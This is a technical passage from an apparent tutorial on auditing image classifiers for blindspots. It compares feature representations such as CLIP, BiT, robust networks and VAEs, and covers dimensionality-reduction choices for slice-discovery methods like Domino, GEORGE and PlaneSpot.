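Classifiers often keep unlabelled attributes that help to predict the label. In a skin-cancer dataset that Sohoni and colleagues studied, about half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch. The labels only distinguish benign from malignant, but a patch helps to predict that a lesion is benign. When the researchers clustered the classifier's features, images with and without patches fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time. The classifier's own features are therefore best suited to finding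 blindspots that come from a shortcut, such as a coloured patch or a chest drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain in the same way why these features held up better on their correlation slices than in their other settings.

The classes a network is trained to recognize also shape its features. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it returned groups such as people at work, tools, and dogs, each covering related classes that the network struggled to tell apart. An auditor can use these groups to see which classes the network confuses, but learns less from them about lighting, viewpoint or image quality.

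A poor group does not prove that the representation is poor. Spotlight found groups of profiles and young children using a face classifier's features. On the same classifier, d'Eon and colleagues found that the images in GEORGE's three highest-loss clusters had little in common except their label. The features evidently contained the concepts that Spotlight found, even though GEORGE's clustering did not reveal them.

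The auditor also has no control over how clearly the classifier's features separate different kinds of image. Sohoni and colleagues trained two small networks on the same labels to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. One was convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters across the whole image, and its features separated the individual digits clearly. The other connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer, and its features separated the digits much less. They could choose a suitable architecture because GEORGE trains its own network, but an auditor usually has to work with one that is already trained.

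### Features of an adversarially robust network

Barlow takes its features from a second network that is harder to mislead with small changes to an image. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training images. Robust training instead solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(h_θ(x′), y) ],

where h_θ is the network with parameters θ, ℓ is the loss, x is a training image with label y, and E denotes the average over the training data. The inner step searches for the altered copy x′ on which the network does worst, within a distance ρ of the original. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that copy. Singla and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with ρ = 3. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, that distance amounts to a change of less than 0.01 per value.

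Robust training makes it easier to find out what a single feature responds to. One way to find out is to alter an image step by step to increase the feature's value. In an ordinary network, faint changes across many pixels can raise a feature sharply, so the altered image looks like the original or gains some noise. A robustly trained network is less sensitive to faint changes, so raising a feature takes a larger change. In practice, that change is often recognisable, such as a more prominent buckle on a purse.

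Singla and colleagues call this procedure a feature attack. They show its results alongside the six images with the highest values of the feature and heatmaps of the regions that contributed to those values. For one feature, the six images all contained sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps highlighted the ground. For another, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one image, its tail in the next and its face in a third. The feature attack exaggerated the limbs and tail, which showed that the feature responds to them.

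Barlow needs readable features because its rules test one feature at a time. A rule such as "feature 1,456 is below 0.36" only helps an engineer who knows that the feature responds to buckles. A clustering method doesn't need readable features, because a person looks at the images in each cluster, not at individual features.

Singla and colleagues tested whether people can read the features by asking 312 crowd workers to describe 1,200 visualisations. Five workers assessed nearly every visualisation, and more than 800 visualisations had average ratings above 3 for both ease of understanding and confidence. The researchers also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, each of whom looked at failures in two classes. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could do so for both. Some of the other four had a feature that mixed concepts, such as sky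 and wires. These results suggest that most robust features are readable, but they don't show how much robust training contributes, because the participants saw no features from an ordinary network for comparison.

The main practical drawback is the need for a robust network. Training one takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because every step includes a search for a harmful alteration. Singla and colleagues could use an existing network because they audited ImageNet classifiers, but an auditor with unusual images might have to train one.

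Singla and colleagues point out that when the audited classifier is an ordinary one, the robust features describe the images but not necessarily anything the classifier uses. An ordinary classifier may rely on fine detail that robust training makes a network ignore, and failures that depend on such detail may not show up in the robust features. When the researchers grouped images by label, a rule on a single feature isolated a substantial weak group in 98% of ImageNet's classes if the audited classifier was the robust network itself, but in only 60% if it was an ordinary one. Part of this gap may arise because robust networks tend to make more errors, so there are more to explain.

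### CLIP and other image-text models

Domino uses models that learn from pairs of images and texts. At each training step, a model such as CLIP processes a batch of n pairs, turning image i into a vector uᵢ and caption j into a vector vⱼ of the same length. For image i, training reduces the loss

−log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / (exp(uᵢ · v₁ / τ) + … + exp(uᵢ · vₙ / τ)) ],

where the dot product uᵢ · vⱼ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is small when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption. Researchers call this contrastive training because the model learns from the contrast between matching and mismatched pairs.

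An attribute helps reduce this loss if it appears in some captions and not in others. Captions often mention people, places, activities and weather, which are also the concepts a person would use to describe a blindspot. They seldom mention which way a zebra faces or exactly where it stands, so training does less to make the model record these details.

Domino needs the images, their labels and the classifier's predictions, but not access to the classifier's internals. An auditor can therefore use it on a commercial service, and can search the same representation when auditing several classifiers. But GEORGE's argument no longer applies, because the classifier's prediction is not a function of the CLIP vector. Two subgroups can have nearly identical CLIP vectors while the classifier does well on one and badly on the other. For example, a classifier might fail on images from one camera because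 of a faint sensor pattern that CLIP does not record.

A single vector also has to represent everything in the image, and the largest or most striking object tends to dominate it. *FailureAtlas* (2025) calls such representations entangled and gives this as a reason why groups found in them often lack coherence. For instance, photographs of one dog breed may have similar vectors whether the dog is on a sofa or in the snow.

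Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a remedy with PE-Core, a newer model of the CLIP type. They assume that an image's vector is roughly the sum of one part for the main object and another for the surroundings:

e(image) ≈ e(class) + e(surroundings).

If the dogs of one breed appear in many different places, averaging their images' vectors should cancel out the surroundings and leave the part that records the breed. Subtracting this average from each image's vector then leaves mostly the part that records the surroundings.

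On photographs of 93 dog breeds, the subtraction worked as intended, and breed no longer determined which images were close together. With the breeds as the groups, the silhouette score fell from 0.64 to −0.13. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to other groups. The clusters now contained puppies, dogs in snow, dogs on furniture or dogs at shows. However, 53% of the test images were not in any cluster. The worst cluster, which contained blurred and low-resolution images, had an accuracy of 71% against about 90% overall, but it had only 14 images, so the classifier made just four mistakes on it.

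Image-text vectors can also record image quality. Alblas and colleagues altered the dog photographs with motion blur, artificial rain or snow, or black areas that hid part of the picture. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 90% to 38%. Their method then divided the images into three clusters, one with rain and snow, one with only black bars, and one that combined blur with another kind of blackout. Mild and severe alterations were clustered together. Captions seldom describe such defects, so these vectors can hold more than captions usually mention.

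The method was less informative about military vehicles. When the researchers applied it to 289 images cut from three videos from Ukraine, the clusters mostly matched the source videos, which the auditor could have read from the file records. Alblas and colleagues suggest that this may be because image-text models are trained on few images of military vehicles and because the surroundings in the videos vary little. If one type of vehicle appears only in snow, its average vector includes the snow, and subtracting that vector removes the snow from every image. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. PE-Core was also the audited classifier here, so the result is little evidence of how well it works as an external representation for some other classifier.

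*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) audits object detectors, which can make several mistakes in one image. A whole-image vector would give all of those mistakes the same representation, so *VISLIX* crops the image to each mistake and again to a region twice as large. It passes both crops through the image encoder of BLIP-2, another image-text model, and joins the resulting vectors. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the larger crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. An auditor of an image classifier could use the same technique when the relevant object is small, but only if the object's position is known.

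Auditors of classifiers for everyday photographs can download a pretrained image-text model. For other kinds of image, they need either a specialised model or a large set of images with matching texts, such as X-rays with radiologists' reports. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that texts from the web may introduce social biases into the search. If captions rarely mention some group of people, the model may represent that group poorly, and the audit could miss a blindspot that affects that group.

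### From a group of images to a name

Because an image-text model places phrases and images in the same space, Domino can suggest a name for each group. It starts with a list of thousands of candidate phrases and computes a vector t for each. It then averages the image vectors in the group, weighting each image by how strongly it belongs, to get ḡ. It also computes the average c̄ of all images in the class that is most common in the group. The suggested name is the phrase with the highest value of

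t · (ḡ − c̄).

Without subtracting the class average, the highest-scoring phrase for a group of car interiors would probably be "car", which is true of every image in the class. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has two numbers, the first measuring how much it relates to cars and the second how much it relates to interiors. If the group average is (0.8, 0.5) and the class average is (0.8, 0.1), the phrase "car", with vector (1, 0), scores 0.8 against the group average, and "interior", with vector (0, 1), scores 0.5. After the subtraction, the group's vector is (0, 0.4), so "car" scores 0 and "interior" scores 0.4.

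Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the suggested names on natural images, where they knew the correct name of each blindspot. They counted a suggested name as correct if it was the known name or a synonym.

| Cause of the blindspot | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation slice | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy-label slice | 39.0% | 48.7% |

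These rates are far above chance, since there are thousands of phrases to choose from. But the first suggestion was wrong in about three cases out of five, so an auditor should treat it as a hypothesis and check it against the images. Domino also can't suggest a phrase that isn't on the list.

Newer methods use a generative model to describe the images instead. Alblas and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster and prompted it for five words describing what they had in common. They then checked the leading words for most of the dog clusters by hand and found that each word applied to between 79% and 100% of the images. The descriptions could still miss an obvious shared feature. One cluster consisted almost entirely of poor-quality footage from a single video, and the classifier was right on only 44% of it. GPT-5 mini described this cluster as "silhouette, color,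 angle, background, lighting" and left out the image quality.

One of the original reasons for choosing CLIP was that its shared image-text space lets an auditor describe a group of images in words. This reason is weaker now, because a generative model like GPT-5 mini can describe any group, whichever representation the method searched to find it.

Another option is to translate the classifier's features into an image-text space. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER does this and then, for each class, computes the difference between the average vectors of correctly classified and misclassified images. It uses this difference to retrieve sentences about attributes that contribute to the errors. This bases the search on the audited classifier's own features, but the translation can't restore an attribute that the classifier has discarded.

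### Encoders that learn from images alone

BiT, short for Big Transfer, is a family of networks that Google trained to classify very large collections of photographs. As with the classifier's own features, the auditor takes the activations of the last hidden layer, 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 version. BiT had to learn many more distinctions than a two-class classifier needs, so it may keep an attribute that the audited classifier discards. It requires no captions and no access to the classifier's hidden layers, but it has no text encoder, so Domino's naming formula does not work with it.

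Sohoni and colleagues tried replacing the classifier's features with BiT's. On CelebA, the share of blond men in the best-matching cluster rose from about 14% to 93%, but the share of all blond men that the cluster contained fell from 88% to 68%. BiT did worse on their other three datasets. In one of them, the classifier decided whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the researchers had removed 95% of the eights from the training data. The classifier's own features yielded a cluster rich in eights in 80% of the trials, while BiT's never did. Learning to classify photographs doesn't require a network to arrange handwritten digits by their value, so an external encoder that works well for one kind of image can work poorly for another.

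Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels. In DINO (self-distillation with no labels), one copy of a network learns to match the output of another copy when the two receive different crops of the same image. *DINO-QPM* (2026) notes that, unlike traditional contrastive methods, DINO doesn't need to compare an image with other images. Its successor, DINOv2, adds a new procedure for selecting training images on a large scale.

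Matching different crops encourages the network to record what they have in common, such as the kind of object, and to ignore the framing. DINO's training also blurs some crops and shifts their colours, which may make it harder to find blindspots made up of blurred or oddly coloured images. *DINO-QPM* builds interpretable classifiers on DINO's features, which is encouraging if people need to understand them, but it doesn't test whether these features help to find blindspots.

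### Codes from a variational autoencoder

Multiaccuracy searches the codes of a VAE. If q(z | x) is the distribution over codes z that the encoder gives for an image x, and x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction, then training in a common form, and up to constant weights, reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the image and those of its reconstruction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard normal distribution. It limits how much information the code can hold, so training pushes the encoder to keep the information that reduces the pixel error most.

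Training to minimise squared reconstruction error favours attributes that affect many pixels. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a reconstruction gets the brightness of the background wrong by 0.1 over 5,000 pixels. The squared error is 5,000 × 0.1² = 50. If the reconstruction instead leaves out a thin tube, making 50 pixels wrong by 0.5 each, the error is 50 × 0.5² = 12.5. Recording the background therefore reduces the error four times as much as recording the tube, even if the tube matters far more to a doctor.

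The same tendency helps with skin colour. Skin covers much of a face photograph, so a code that left out its colour would give a poor reconstruction. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why VAE codes might reveal failures on dark-skinned women better than the classifier's own layers. In their experiments, the VAE codes led to the lowest overall error after correction, but the error with the classifier's layers was almost as low, and those layers did better for some groups.

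Training a VAE takes many images of the relevant kind but no labels, captions or access to the classifier. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 portraits. The faces are similar in size and position, which makes the portraits easier to compress than ordinary photographs. Singla and colleagues consider VAE feature extraction hard to scale to collections as large and varied as ImageNet.

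Images with similar codes may also show different subjects. A photo of a zebra on dry grass may have a code closer to a 
horse's on the same grass than to a zebra's in a snowy zoo. VAE codes are therefore better for finding blindspots that depend on colour, lighting or overall layout than those that depend on which objects are present.

### Requirements, gains and costs

| Representation | Requirements | Gains | Costs |
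|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own features | Access to the last hidden layer | No extra model; often records the classifier's shortcuts | Can lack attributes the classifier discards; quality varies with the classifier |
| Features of a robust network | A robust network trained on similar images | People can interpret many single features | Expensive to train; can miss fine detail the classifier relies on |
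| CLIP and similar models | A pretrained image-text model, or many images with texts | Works without access to hidden layers; records many nameable concepts; can suggest names | Main object dominates; weaker on subjects rare in the training data |
| BiT, DINO and similar encoders | A pretrained image encoder | Works without access to hidden layers or captions | No built-in link to text; can miss distinctions specific to the task |
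| VAE codes | Many unlabelled images of the same kind | Records colour, lighting and layout | Can lose small objects; hard to scale to varied photographs |

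## Compare the classifier's own features with external ones

Two teams kept Domino's clustering and changed only the representation. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP clearly beat the classifier's own features on photographs, while Plumb and colleagues found the reverse on SpotCheck's drawings of squares and circles.

### Photographs, X-rays and brain recordings

On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared CLIP, BiT, the classifier's own features and the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so its score shows how well the clustering works with only the labels, the predictions and whatever crude image information the random layers preserve.

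With simulated classifiers, CLIP reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.570 (95% confidence interval 0.554 to 0.586). BiT was 9 percentage points lower and the random network 23 points lower, at about 0.34. The random network got about 60% of CLIP's score, so much of Domino's success in this test doesn't depend on a good representation. This part of the experiment could not include the classifier's own features because simulated classifiers have none.

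With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. BiT was trained without captions, so the tie suggests that training on text was not the main advantage. The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own features was much smaller on correlation slices, where the classifier relies on a shortcut.

For chest X-rays, the researchers used ConVIRT and MIMIC-CLIP, two encoders trained on X-rays and radiology reports. With simulated classifiers, ConVIRT scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT, the best encoder trained without text. With trained classifiers, the classifier's own features were the worst option on rare and noisy-label slices but competitive on correlation slices.

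The EEG experiment compared features from a model trained on recordings and their written reports with those of a seizure classifier. With simulated predictions, the first model's features scored 0.697 and the classifier's scored 0.532. This result is less certain than the ones for images because there were only 30 settings and the confidence intervals just overlap (0.605 to 0.784 and 0.459 to 0.608).

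The scores with trained classifiers may understate the value of the classifier's own features. Yu and colleagues checked listed groups in the public version of the test and found that some are not real blindspots. The classifier's own features won't necessarily separate such groups. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be large to explain all 15 points.

### The opposite result on SpotCheck

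Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on their 100 SpotCheck classifiers a second time, replacing CLIP with each classifier's own features.

| Method | Representation | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Domino | Classifier's own features | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | Classifier's own features | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own features | 0.88 | 0.02 |

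The discovery rates have standard errors of 0.03 or 0.04, so the rise from 0.64 to 0.80 is unlikely to be due to chance. The change closed Domino's gap with Spotlight and two thirds of its gap with PlaneSpot. It also reduced the false discovery rate, so Domino did not find more blindspots simply by returning looser groups.

The choice of representation may also affect which blindspots a method can find. All four methods that Plumb and colleagues tested were less likely to find blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. But PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which search the classifier's own features, were generally less affected by which features defined a blindspot than Domino and Barlow, which use another network. These methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with Domino alone.

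On COCO's photographs, Domino with CLIP did better than Spotlight, the reverse of their order on SpotCheck. This doesn't show that CLIP is better for photographs, because PlaneSpot did at least as well as Domino using the classifiers' own features. Those features were evidently enough to find many of the blindspots, so at least part of Spotlight's poor result must come from the way it searches. Plumb and colleagues tried Domino with the classifier's own features only on SpotCheck, so we don't know how much CLIP helped Domino on COCO.

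### Image type or the cause of the blindspot?

Plumb and colleagues suggest that the type of image explains the conflict. CLIP was trained on images and text from the web, which resemble COCO's photographs much more than SpotCheck's drawings, so it may represent "a zebra with a person" well and "a striped orange square on a speckled background" poorly.

The cause of the blindspot could also matter. SpotCheck's flipped labels force a classifier to distinguish the affected pictures from the rest, whereas ordinary training on a rare group does not. This explanation is an inference that the experiments only partly test.

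A short calculation shows how strongly flipped labels push a classifier to recognise the group. Suppose that a blindspot contains a share s of the pictures with squares, and that a fraction α of its training labels wrongly say "no square". A classifier that cannot tell these pictures from other squares does best by giving "no square" a probability of sα every time. Its average loss is then H(sα), where

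H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A classifier that recognises the blindspot can give "no square" a probability of α inside it and zero outside it, for an average loss of sH(α). Recognising the blindspot therefore reduces the loss by

H(sα) − sH(α).

A typical SpotCheck blindspot with five features, one of which is the square itself, covers about one in 16 pictures with squares. When all of the blindspot's labels are flipped, recognising it reduces the average loss by 0.23. The reduction is about 0.05 when 30% of the labels are flipped, and zero when they are all correct. This fits the earlier result that flipping 30% of the labels rarely induced the intended blindspots. In Domino's noisy-label slices, at most 30% of the labels are flipped, so these slices differ from SpotCheck's blindspots even though both involve wrong labels.

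Results from GEORGE help to separate the two explanations, because Sohoni and colleagues compared the classifier's own features with BiT on four datasets.

| Images | Cause of the blindspot | Better representation |
|---|---|---|
| SpotCheck drawings | All labels flipped | Classifier's own features |
| Photographs in Domino's test | Rare subclass, or up to 30% wrong labels | CLIP and BiT |
| Photographs in Domino's test | Shortcut | CLIP, by a much smaller margin |
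| Chest X-rays | Rare subclass, or up to 30% wrong labels | External encoders |
| Chest X-rays | Shortcut | About equal |
| Handwritten digits | Rare subclass | Classifier's own features |
| Waterbirds | Shortcut | Classifier's own features |
| Skin lesions | Shortcut | Classifier's own features |
| Blond men in CelebA | Rare subclass and shortcut | BiT |

Image type explains the results for drawings and handwritten digits, which look unlike the photographs that CLIP and BiT learned from. It doesn't explain why BiT did worse than the classifier's own features on Waterbirds, whose images are photographed birds pasted onto photographed backgrounds. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that task-specific information mattered on the three datasets where BiT did worse. *HiBug2* raises a similar problem with CLIP, whose features are hard to cluster by the attributes that matter for a particular task.

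The X-ray results are the best evidence that the cause of a blindspot matters. All the X-rays came from one collection, and the classifier's own features matched the external encoders only when the classifier relied on a shortcut. The photographs in Domino's test show the same pattern but are less informative, because image type and cause vary together. In the public version, all the correlation slices are portraits from CelebA, while the rare and noisy-label slices come from ImageNet.

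However, a classifier can represent a rare group even when training doesn't require it to. In the digit experiment, the classifier's own features revealed the rare eights in most trials. Eights look different from fives and nines, and the features can retain this difference.

Blindspots that arise in ordinary training can also be visible in the classifier's own features. Plumb and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of these features for classifiers trained on ImageNet, COCO and CelebA, then looked for blindspots that earlier researchers had reported. Most were visible in the maps, including brown pigs, which a classifier recognised less reliably than pink ones.

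For the tench, a freshwater fish, the map improved on the earlier description by other researchers, who had reported that a classifier relied on the hands of people holding the fish. On the map, the classifier did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, but worse on tench underwater. Plumb and colleagues then collected 40 new images of each kind from the web. The classifier recognised all 40 held fish, 39 netted fish and 35 underwater fish. This order matches the map, though the samples are small.

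Plumb and colleagues could not see one reported blindspot on their map. Barlow, which uses the features of a robust network, had found that a classifier did worse on tiger cats when the image was not a close-up of the face. The map did show a different group, grey tiger cats indoors. Plumb and colleagues were also looking for groups they already knew about, which is easier than finding them without a description.

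Neither image type nor the cause of the blindspots explains all the results, and both probably matter. A direct test would use COCO classifiers with two kinds of blindspot, some from flipped labels and some from rare but correctly labelled groups, and run Domino on each classifier, once with CLIP embeddings and once with the classifier's own features. If CLIP did better on both kinds, image type would be the better explanation of the conflicting results. If the classifier's own features did better only on the blindspots from flipped labels, the cause of the blindspots would be the better explanation.

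### The disputed case of blond men

CelebA provides the most striking result in favour of an external encoder. As the previous section described, BiT produced a much purer cluster of blond men than the classifier's own features did. This also improved the new classifier that GEORGE trains with the help of its clusters. Sohoni and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst true subgroup:

| Training method | Accuracy on the worst subgroup |
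|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% |
| GEORGE with the classifier's own features | 53.7% |
| GEORGE with BiT | 87.3% |
| Training with the true subgroup labels | 89.3% |

BiT's clusters were almost as useful as the true labels, although the new classifier's overall accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary training. BiT's clusters also gave a better estimate of how serious the blindspot was. The ordinary classifier's accuracy on its worst subgroup was 40.3%. Its accuracy on the worst cluster was 33.9% when the clusters came from BiT and 56.7% when they came from its own features, which would have led an auditor to think the problem much milder than it was.

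But this comparison changed the dimensionality reduction and the clustering method as well as the representation. For the classifier's own features, Sohoni and colleagues kept only the "loss component", a single number, and grouped the images with a Gaussian mixture. For BiT, they kept all 2,048 numbers and used k-means. The blond men may have been distinct in the classifier's own features before the reduction to one number mixed them with other faces that were hard to classify.

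Plumb and colleagues found some support for this. On their two-dimensional map of a CelebA classifier's own features, blond men occupied a visibly different region from most blond women. The map also showed a group of blond women playing sports, for whom the classifier's average confidence was only 50%. This suggests that the features contained information distinguishing blond men from most blond women. It doesn't show that an automatic method would have isolated the men, because Plumb and colleagues inspected the map by eye, used a different classifier and already knew which group to look for.

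More recent work shows how much the grouping rule matters. Yu and colleagues audited another blond-hair classifier, which was right on 76.4% of blond faces. Their method, MCSD, and Domino both used CLIP and returned groups with almost the same accuracy, 33.8% and 34.6% respectively. The images sampled from MCSD's group all showed men, but only somewhat more than half of those from Domino's group did.

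Changing the external encoder made less difference. The classifier's accuracy on the group MCSD found was 29.3% with another version of CLIP and 32.8% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the sampled images still had a recognisable common theme. These results suggest that an auditor of portraits doesn't need the newest encoder or one trained on text. Yu and colleagues did not include the classifier's own features in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether an external encoder is necessary.

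The CelebA case is therefore good evidence against reducing the classifier's features to a single measure of error, but much weaker evidence against using the features themselves.

### Choose a starting point, then run both

For everyday photographs, CLIP or BiT is the better starting point, especially if the auditor suspects that the classifier fails on a rare kind of image. For medical images, an encoder trained on the same kind of image is better, if one exists. The classifier's own features are better when the images look unlike anything in the available encoders' training data. They are also reasonable when the auditor suspects a shortcut, because in that case they do about as well as external features and require no second model.

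An auditor rarely knows in advance why a classifier fails, so it is safer to run the same method on both representations. This requires little extra computing. Yu and colleagues report that Domino took 1.3 seconds on 3,056 portraits and 26.3 seconds on 16,811. On the whole of CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues needed 46 minutes to compute BiT's features and cluster them, compared with about two and a half hours to train the classifier. The larger burden is on the auditor's time, since there are up to 20 groups to inspect if each run returns ten.

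The auditor should make this comparison on the classifier under audit, because results can differ between networks. When Konforti and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with a DenseNet-121 on Waterbirds, Domino's precision-at-10 fell from 0.53 to 0.42. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.09 and 0.06, so part of this drop may be noise.

The representation that produces the tightest clusters can be the wrong choice. Sohoni and colleagues found that BiT's clusters had lower silhouette scores than those from the classifier's own features on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT was far better. They suggest checking which clusters match the subgroups more closely on a small set of images with known subgroup labels.

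Without such labels, the auditor should keep both lists. If a group in one list shares most of its images with a group in the other, the auditor can inspect them together. This overlap doesn't prove that the blindspot is real, because both runs use the same test labels, so a batch of mislabelled images can appear in both lists. A group that appears in only one list is also worth inspecting, because the other representation may lack the concept, as may have happened with the tiger cats.

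## Decide whether to reduce the dimensions, and how far

A ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 numbers, and BiT uses 2,048. An auditor can search for blindspots using all of these numbers, as Spotlight does, or reduce them to fewer first. Domino reduces them to 128 per image, and PlaneSpot to two. Reduction can make groups of images easier to find, but it discards information, possibly including what distinguishes a blindspot from other images.

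### Why groups are harder to find in many dimensions

Clustering works if images of the same kind are closer together than images of different kinds. Suppose each image has d independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two random images is then 2d on average, with a standard deviation of √(8d). In two dimensions, both figures are 4, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 512 dimensions, the average is 1,024 and the standard deviation is only 64, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart.

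Now suppose that zebras with people differ from other zebras in one feature, by four standard deviations. This adds 4² = 16 to the expected squared distance between an image from one group and an image from the other. In two dimensions, the expected squared distance rises from 4 to 20, which is easy to detect. In 512 dimensions, it rises from 1,024 to 1,040, only a quarter of the squared distance's standard deviation. The groups differ by as much as before, but the 511 irrelevant features obscure the difference.

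A Gaussian mixture also has to estimate the shape of each cluster. A full covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With d features, this takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers, which is 6 for 3 features and 131,328 for 512. A cluster of 100 images has only 51,200 feature values at 512 dimensions, far too few to determine the full matrix. A diagonal covariance matrix needs only 512 numbers, but it assumes that the features vary independently within each cluster.

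With many dimensions, the classifier's error can also have too little effect on the distances between images. If a method appends one number for the error to 512 features, each with the same variance as that number, the error accounts for about 0.2% of the squared distance between two images on average. With two features, it would account for a third. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending the loss and running a standard clustering method often failed to find weak groups, probably because the loss contributed so little to the distance.

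Besides reducing the dimensions, you can scale up the error to give it more influence. With k-means, which uses raw distances, multiplying the error by 16 would also raise its share to a third, since 16² / (512 + 16²) = 1/3. Domino instead gives the label and the prediction their own terms in its mixture model.

Real features are less troublesome than this arithmetic suggests, because they are rarely independent. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that a few dimensions often account for most of the variation in data with many features. The full representation is therefore easier to search than 512 independent features would be, and a good reduction need not lose much.

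### What PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and scvis preserve

PCA finds the direction along which the images vary most, then repeats this among the directions at right angles to those already found. An image's new coordinates are its positions along the first few of these directions. No other linear method keeps more of the variance in the same number of dimensions. PCA never increases the distance between two images, so any gap it shows between groups also exists in the original features. It can still hide a small blindspot, because the feature that separates the blindspot may vary little across the whole class and be discarded.

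t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For every pair of images i and j, it computes a number pᵢⱼ that is large if they are close neighbours in the original features, and a number qᵢⱼ that is large if they are close on the map. It then moves the points on the map to reduce

Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

If two images have p = 0.01 but are placed far enough apart that q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) ≈ 0.023 to the sum. A pair with p close to zero adds almost nothing wherever its points are. The map therefore preserves neighbours fairly well, but distances between separate clusters mean little.

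UMAP also preserves neighbours. It links each image to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked images together on the map and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. scvis combines t-SNE's objective with that of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image's features and the second rebuilds them. The autoencoder part penalises a position on the map if the second network cannot rebuild the features from it.

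The techniques also differ in whether they can place new images on an existing map. PCA and scvis learn a function that turns features into coordinates, so an auditor can apply it to any later image. t-SNE and standard UMAP learn only the positions of the images they started with, although common UMAP software can estimate a position for a new image while holding the old map fixed.

| Technique | Usual number of dimensions | New images | Main computing cost |
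|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 to 100 | Yes | One matrix decomposition |
| t-SNE | 2 or 3 | No | Many rounds of comparing pairs of images |
| UMAP | 2 to 10 | Approximately | Finding neighbours, then many small adjustments |
| scvis | 2 in PlaneSpot | Yes | Training a small neural network |

The usual numbers of dimensions for PCA, t-SNE and UMAP come from de Bodt and colleagues. Plumb and colleagues chose scvis over t-SNE because scvis is more efficient on large datasets. For 10,000 images, plain t-SNE compares about 50 million pairs in each iteration, though faster versions approximate most of these comparisons.

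Computing time is a minor concern for most audits. Sohoni and colleagues report that on Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images, GEORGE's clustering stage took one minute and training the first classifier took 90 minutes. On CelebA, with about 163,000 training images, clustering took 17 minutes and training the first classifier took 177 minutes.

### Domino reduces for speed, GEORGE for better clusters

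Domino uses PCA to reduce long representations, for example those with more than 256 numbers, to 128 dimensions. Eyuboglu and colleagues do this to speed up fitting the mixture model. PCA may also suit the model's diagonal covariance matrices, because PCA coordinates are uncorrelated across the whole dataset, though they can still be correlated within a cluster.

GEORGE reduces the features much further because Sohoni and colleagues found that UMAP usually improved the clusters. They kept two UMAP dimensions for handwritten digits and skin lesions. For Waterbirds and CelebA they didn't use UMAP, only the "loss component", a single number for each image. On Waterbirds, this gave much better results than UMAP. To make the loss component more informative, they also trained the first classifier with stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which spread out the images' values.

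Two of their other results count against reducing the dimensions by default. Joining the UMAP coordinates to the loss component made GEORGE worse, and BiT's 2,048 raw features gave somewhat better clusters than BiT features reduced with UMAP. Clustering the raw features with k-means avoided estimating an enormous covariance matrix.

GEORGE chooses between representations by their silhouette score, which is risky when they differ in their number of dimensions. For an image at an average distance a from its own cluster and b from the nearest other cluster, the score is

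(b − a) / max(a, b).

In the zebra example above, a is about 2 and b about 4.5 in two dimensions, so the score is about 0.55. In 512 dimensions, a is about 32 and b about 32.2, so the score is below 0.01, even though the groups differ by exactly the same amount. This may be why BiT's clusters had such low scores, even on CelebA. The score is useful for comparing clusterings of the same points, but not for deciding how many dimensions to keep.

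### How PlaneSpot works

For the class "animal", PlaneSpot starts with a table G of the classifier's features, with one row for each of the n images, and a column H of the classifier's confidence that each image shows an animal. Every image does show an animal, so a low confidence means a mistake or a near miss.

PlaneSpot trains scvis on G to get the map coordinates. Their scale is arbitrary, so PlaneSpot subtracts each column's minimum and divides by its range. If S̄ is the rescaled table, the points that PlaneSpot clusters are the rows of

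R = [S̄ ; w · H],

which has three columns: two for the map and one for the confidence, multiplied by the weight w.

A Gaussian mixture with k clusters is then fitted for several values of k, and PlaneSpot keeps the k with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

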